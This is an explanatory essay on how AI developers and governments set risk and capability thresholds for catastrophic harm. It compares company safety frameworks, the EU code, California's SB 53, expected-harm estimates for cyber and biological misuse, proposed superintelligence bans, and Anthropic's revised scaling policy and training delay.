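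A useful survey would have to describe the benefits and the catastrophe, then give different people different chances of catastrophe, ranging from perhaps 10 percent down to one in a billion. If it tested only 1, 5 and 10 percent, and most people refused at each level, we couldn't tell whether they had a threshold below 1 percent or were ignoring the number. Testing smaller chances would help separate the two groups, because only people with a threshold would start to accept once the chance fell below it.

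### When is the same answer a mistake?

Refusing to take a risk at both a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of harm can be sensible or mistaken, depending on the reward. Suppose a man thinks a certain shock is as bad as losing $20, and an experimenter offers him 10 cents to take part. He should refuse if the chance of a shock is above half a percent, so he is right to refuse at both 1 percent and 99 percent. If the offer is $5, he should refuse only above 25 percent. Refusing at 99 percent is still right, but refusing at 1 percent is a mistake, because he is turning down $5 to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents.

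The people in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment were instead naming a price, which should rise with the chance of harm, so their nearly equal payments were a mistake whatever they thought of electric shocks. A payment to reduce a risk should likewise rise with the amount of risk it removes, so the director can rightly refuse at both 5 and 6 percent and still pay for a safeguard that lowers the chance from 6 to 5 percent.

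Her refusals are correct if both chances exceed a threshold that she can justify on other grounds, such as people's rights or a weighing of harms and benefits. The feeling that 5 and 6 percent are alike can't justify the threshold. She would have the same feeling even if extinction were only 17 times as bad as success is good, and by expected value she should then go ahead at 5 percent. If people can feel much the same about a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of a shock, she can't use the feeling to work out where a threshold lies.

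A government that based its safety budget on the public's feelings would also spend the money in the wrong places. By Tversky and Kahneman's weights, cutting a risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero is worth three times as much as cutting it from 6 percent to 5, though each cut prevents 83 million expected deaths. Zeckhauser and Sunstein partly defend paying extra for certainty, on the grounds that fear is itself a harm and reassurance a real benefit. But nobody can buy certainty against extinction, because war, disease and asteroids would still pose a risk even if AI were perfectly safe.

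## How do AI developers and governments decide when the risk is too high?

The director compares her safety team's estimate with a risk threshold, which is a limit on the chance of a given harm. An example would be a rule that the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the leading AI developers has published a rule that works this way. They test what a model can do and compare the result with a capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test for the ability, whereas nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of the attack.

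The harms also differ from the one the director fears. Most of the rules concern biological attacks or cyberattacks, which might kill anywhere from dozens of people to millions. They address loss of human control mainly through thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and none of the rules depends on anyone's p(doom).

### From a probability to an ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first full account of how to combine risk thresholds with capability thresholds. It argues that risk thresholds are better in principle because they limit harm directly, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. It therefore recommends that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

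To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. Each attempt may then have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If experts judge that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would raise that chance to 1 in 10,000, this ability is over the capability threshold. Safeguards that turned away nine of the ten groups would bring the risk back to the limit. Raising the limit by a fifth, the same proportional increase as from 5 to 6 percent, would almost certainly not change the capability threshold, because no test of laboratory skill is that precise.

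A risk threshold has to be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of harm. American rocket launch regulators used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with one limit for all three, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the earlier total of 90.

Koessler and colleagues' best argument for setting a numerical risk limit in advance is that it stops a company from seeing its risk estimate first and then deciding that much risk is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The researchers suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the overall estimate. They also warn against counting the risk from competitors' future models as background risk, since each company could then act recklessly because it expected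 the others to. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

They also criticized existing capability thresholds because companies asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict, for the same reason the any-chance claim is. Official advice sometimes has a similar flaw. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidance from the US standards agency NIST that development should stop when "catastrophic risks are present" until developers can manage them sufficiently. Read literally, the first part rules out development if there is any chance of catastrophe. The word "sufficiently" implies a threshold, but the guidance doesn't define it.

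More AI companies have adopted capability thresholds since 2024, but the use of probabilities has not spread. Koessler and colleagues found three companies with published capability thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation group METR in which nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. Meta calls its thresholds "risk thresholds". According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), they start from outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and work back to the abilities required. Because they don't state a probability of those outcomes, they are not risk thresholds in the sense used here.

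### The rules now in force

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate. The day after the companies made these promises, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but by January 2026 there was still no authoritative set.

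The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must define tiers for each large-scale risk, based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, and there must be a safety margin. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model. Developers set these criteria themselves, but the European Commission can object. Since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine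 providers 3%*.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for the harm in a catastrophe but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars for each violation of it.

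The companies' own frameworks have the same gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and sets two capability levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) comes closest to the language of risk, because its thresholds for biological and cyber attacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for that harm. Anthropic's policy has changed most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect in July 2026, the latest in a series of revisions since February that are built around regular public reports on risk. Anthropic says an April revision lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, request outside reviews of these reports and approve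 the reviewers.

| Rule | Numbers it contains | Who decides | What happens when the line is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Each company | Safeguards, or no development or release if they are not enough |
| EU code | None for acceptable risk | Each company, under the Commission's supervision | Safeguards, restricted release or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion | Each company | The company follows its own framework or risks a fine |
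| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | None | Internal governance bodies | Safeguards, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Anthropic | Twice the expected rate of AI progress | The company, with outside review | A public argument that the risk is low, with no promise to pause alone |

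The numbers in the table describe how large a harm would be or how fast AI is improving. None is a probability, so a reader can't tell from these rules whether they allow a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

Words are also easier to reinterpret than numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2026 the company wrote that this wording, taken at face value, already covered its Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It called that reading very literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. The company may well be right about the danger, but when a model appears to cross a threshold and the developer concludes that the threshold was badly worded, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is correcting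 a mistake or making an excuse.

Companies have also erred on the side of caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that it was, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, as Huw Price recommends.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies said a company "may consider" a step such as pausing but did not make clear who could order or veto it, and several measured risk relative to competitors. Seven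 of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to missing science. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance, where companies could copy other industries, and narrowest for analysing risk. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Some of the graders had helped to write the framework they used, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy, which scored highest.

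### Can expected harm set a common threshold?

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the programme Koessler and colleagues had proposed, and to find minimum thresholds that every company could share. They covered cyber attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

For each kind of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences. For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at a cost of 4 million dollars each. That makes 100 billion dollars. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add a tenth as many attempts again, 60 percent of them successful. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × 4 million,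 or 12 billion dollars a year. (This leaves the existing attackers unchanged. If they used the model too and had the same success, the extra harm would be 32 billion.)

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model anyone can use would cause 67.9 billion dollars a year in extra harm across ten kinds of attack. They compare this with the billion-dollar figure in California's law, although that figure is for one incident rather than a year. To bring the yearly harm below a billion dollars, a company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with a public model. They estimate that restricting the model to vetted customers would lower the harm to 0.3 billion dollars, and keeping it inside the company would nearly eliminate it. Whether an ability is acceptable can therefore depend on who can use it, which a capability threshold alone doesn't capture.

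The proposed threshold is crossed if a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once within a fixed computation limit. No model had done this before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

However, this threshold doesn't follow from the calculation. By the same figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add 49.9 billion dollars of harm a year, nearly all of it through phishing, fraud and other simple crimes. That is 50 times the benchmark, so much weaker models would already have exceeded a limit on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold doesn't rest on the dollar figures, and defend it as the point where a new kind of ability appears and companies can hardly dispute that something has changed. This is a sensible point at which to raise an alarm, but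 it doesn't settle how much harm is too much.

The test is also noisier than it looks. They require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't decide the result, but with the statistical method they name, one success is always enough to meet that requirement. Bad luck can also decide the result. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that completes it 6 percent of the time has a 54 percent chance.

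The researchers say that most of the other inputs are their own guesses. Worldwide losses from cybercrime might be anywhere from 100 billion to a trillion dollars a year, and nobody has measured how well companies' checks on customers keep criminals out. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. The conclusion about public access would hold even if these inputs were far off, because 67.9 billion is so far above the limit of one billion. The conclusion about vetted customers is much less certain, because 0.3 billion is much closer to that limit.

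They could not set a threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but an attack can still fail because the attackers can't obtain the materials or turn them into a usable weapon. Large gains at the first stage may therefore barely change the overall chance of success. (If attackers have several ways to complete a stage, the chances have to be combined differently, because simple multiplication understates the danger.) They lacked a credible estimate of how much AI helps at the difficult stages. Successful sophisticated attacks are too rare to check such an estimate against, and no test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack.

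Anthropic has come closest to such a test. Its trials compared the scores of plans that experts made with and without a model's help, and a doubling of the score was the agreed warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. A later model seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company published no margins of error, so a rule that treated 1.97 and 2 as opposite results might be relying on noise.

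For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a rate of progress that the three companies' rules have in common. They don't calculate harm, because nothing like this research has happened before. Anthropic's threshold involves AI progress at twice the expected rate, which adds 12 extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, that gives 15 months of progress in three months, which is also 12 extra. They therefore propose a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months.

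The equivalence holds only for those exact durations. Progress at four times the trend for a whole year would bring 36 extra months of progress, three times as much, without crossing the proposed line. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the company's earlier trend by one index of test scores. That is well below five times the trend. It is above the doubling in Anthropic's own rule, but the rule also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Nobody has linked any rate of progress to a chance of losing control, so this threshold doesn't limit risk in the sense that Koessler and colleagues intended.

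Two 2026 surveys of the field describe the same obstacles. One of them, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), drew on a workshop of 22 experts. It notes that the EU code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The survey compares two ways forward. One builds separate estimates for chosen scenarios, as Anterola and colleagues do. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of each event depends on earlier ones and changes as evidence arrives. These can represent how one step of an attack depends on another, but they require many probabilities that experts find hard to supply.

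*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of problem: disagreements among scientists, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to do what everyone already agrees on. More research could help with the missing estimates for biological weapons, but a company with no internal audit doesn't need more research to set one up.

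### Rules that name no probability

Some people would rather prohibit the most dangerous systems than wait for better estimates. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

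This rule would forbid proceeding at either 5 or 6 percent, because scientists could not agree that either risk was safe. Like Russell's limit, it would also forbid a system whose true risk was one in a billion if nobody had yet shown this. The requirement for public support partly addresses Häggström's concern about consent. But the rule still depends on a threshold, because two scientists who both estimated the risk at 0.1 percent might disagree about whether that was safe. They could not reach a consensus until they agreed on how much risk counts as safe.

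Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not passed. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

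A list of banned precursor traits is a type of capability threshold. Legislators can write one without estimating a probability, but they have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to forbid. A broad list could ban systems already in use, which is the worry in the magazine's headline, while a narrow list might miss a dangerous system. How broad the list should be depends partly on how likely each ability is to lead to disaster, so that likelihood matters when legislators draft the rule rather than when regulators enforce it.

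### When competitors don't stop

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked much like a halt rule. As applied in May 2025, it let the company release a model only if the model's abilities were well below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Many people understood the policy as a promise to stop when the safeguards were not ready, even if other developers continued.

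Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which it separates from the company's own plans, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company's main reason for the change was that safety is "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on several developers. A company that stopped alone might lose its influence without making the world safer, and so might the director if a rival were nearly certain to build the machine anyway. Google DeepMind's framework also says that its measures protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

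The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had always allowed revisions, and warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had kept to the letter of its policy, which allowed revisions, but this only partly answers him, because a promise to stop matters most when competitors are not stopping, and that is when the company withdrew it. GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues worked, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged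 honesty about constraints better than commitments the company would not keep, and welcomed the new risk reports, while noting that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Its main worry was that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Two months later, Anthropic's thresholds failed to cover an obvious case. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both completed the simulated network attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Mythos Preview did better on the test but crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which no longer included cyber attacks as a category. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations anyway, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* So a company can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders can't know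 beforehand whether it will be.

Criticism continued in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the statement's complaint that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision.

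Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He didn't attribute it to crossing a threshold either, so the company decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to resume.

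The training delay may have little effect on the wider race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continue at Anthropic during the delay, and other companies have not stopped. But even a small reduction in risk would justify such a short postponement. About 510,000 people die in three days. Even if advanced AI would have saved them all, the delay is worthwhile if six weeks of work on security and alignment lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points.
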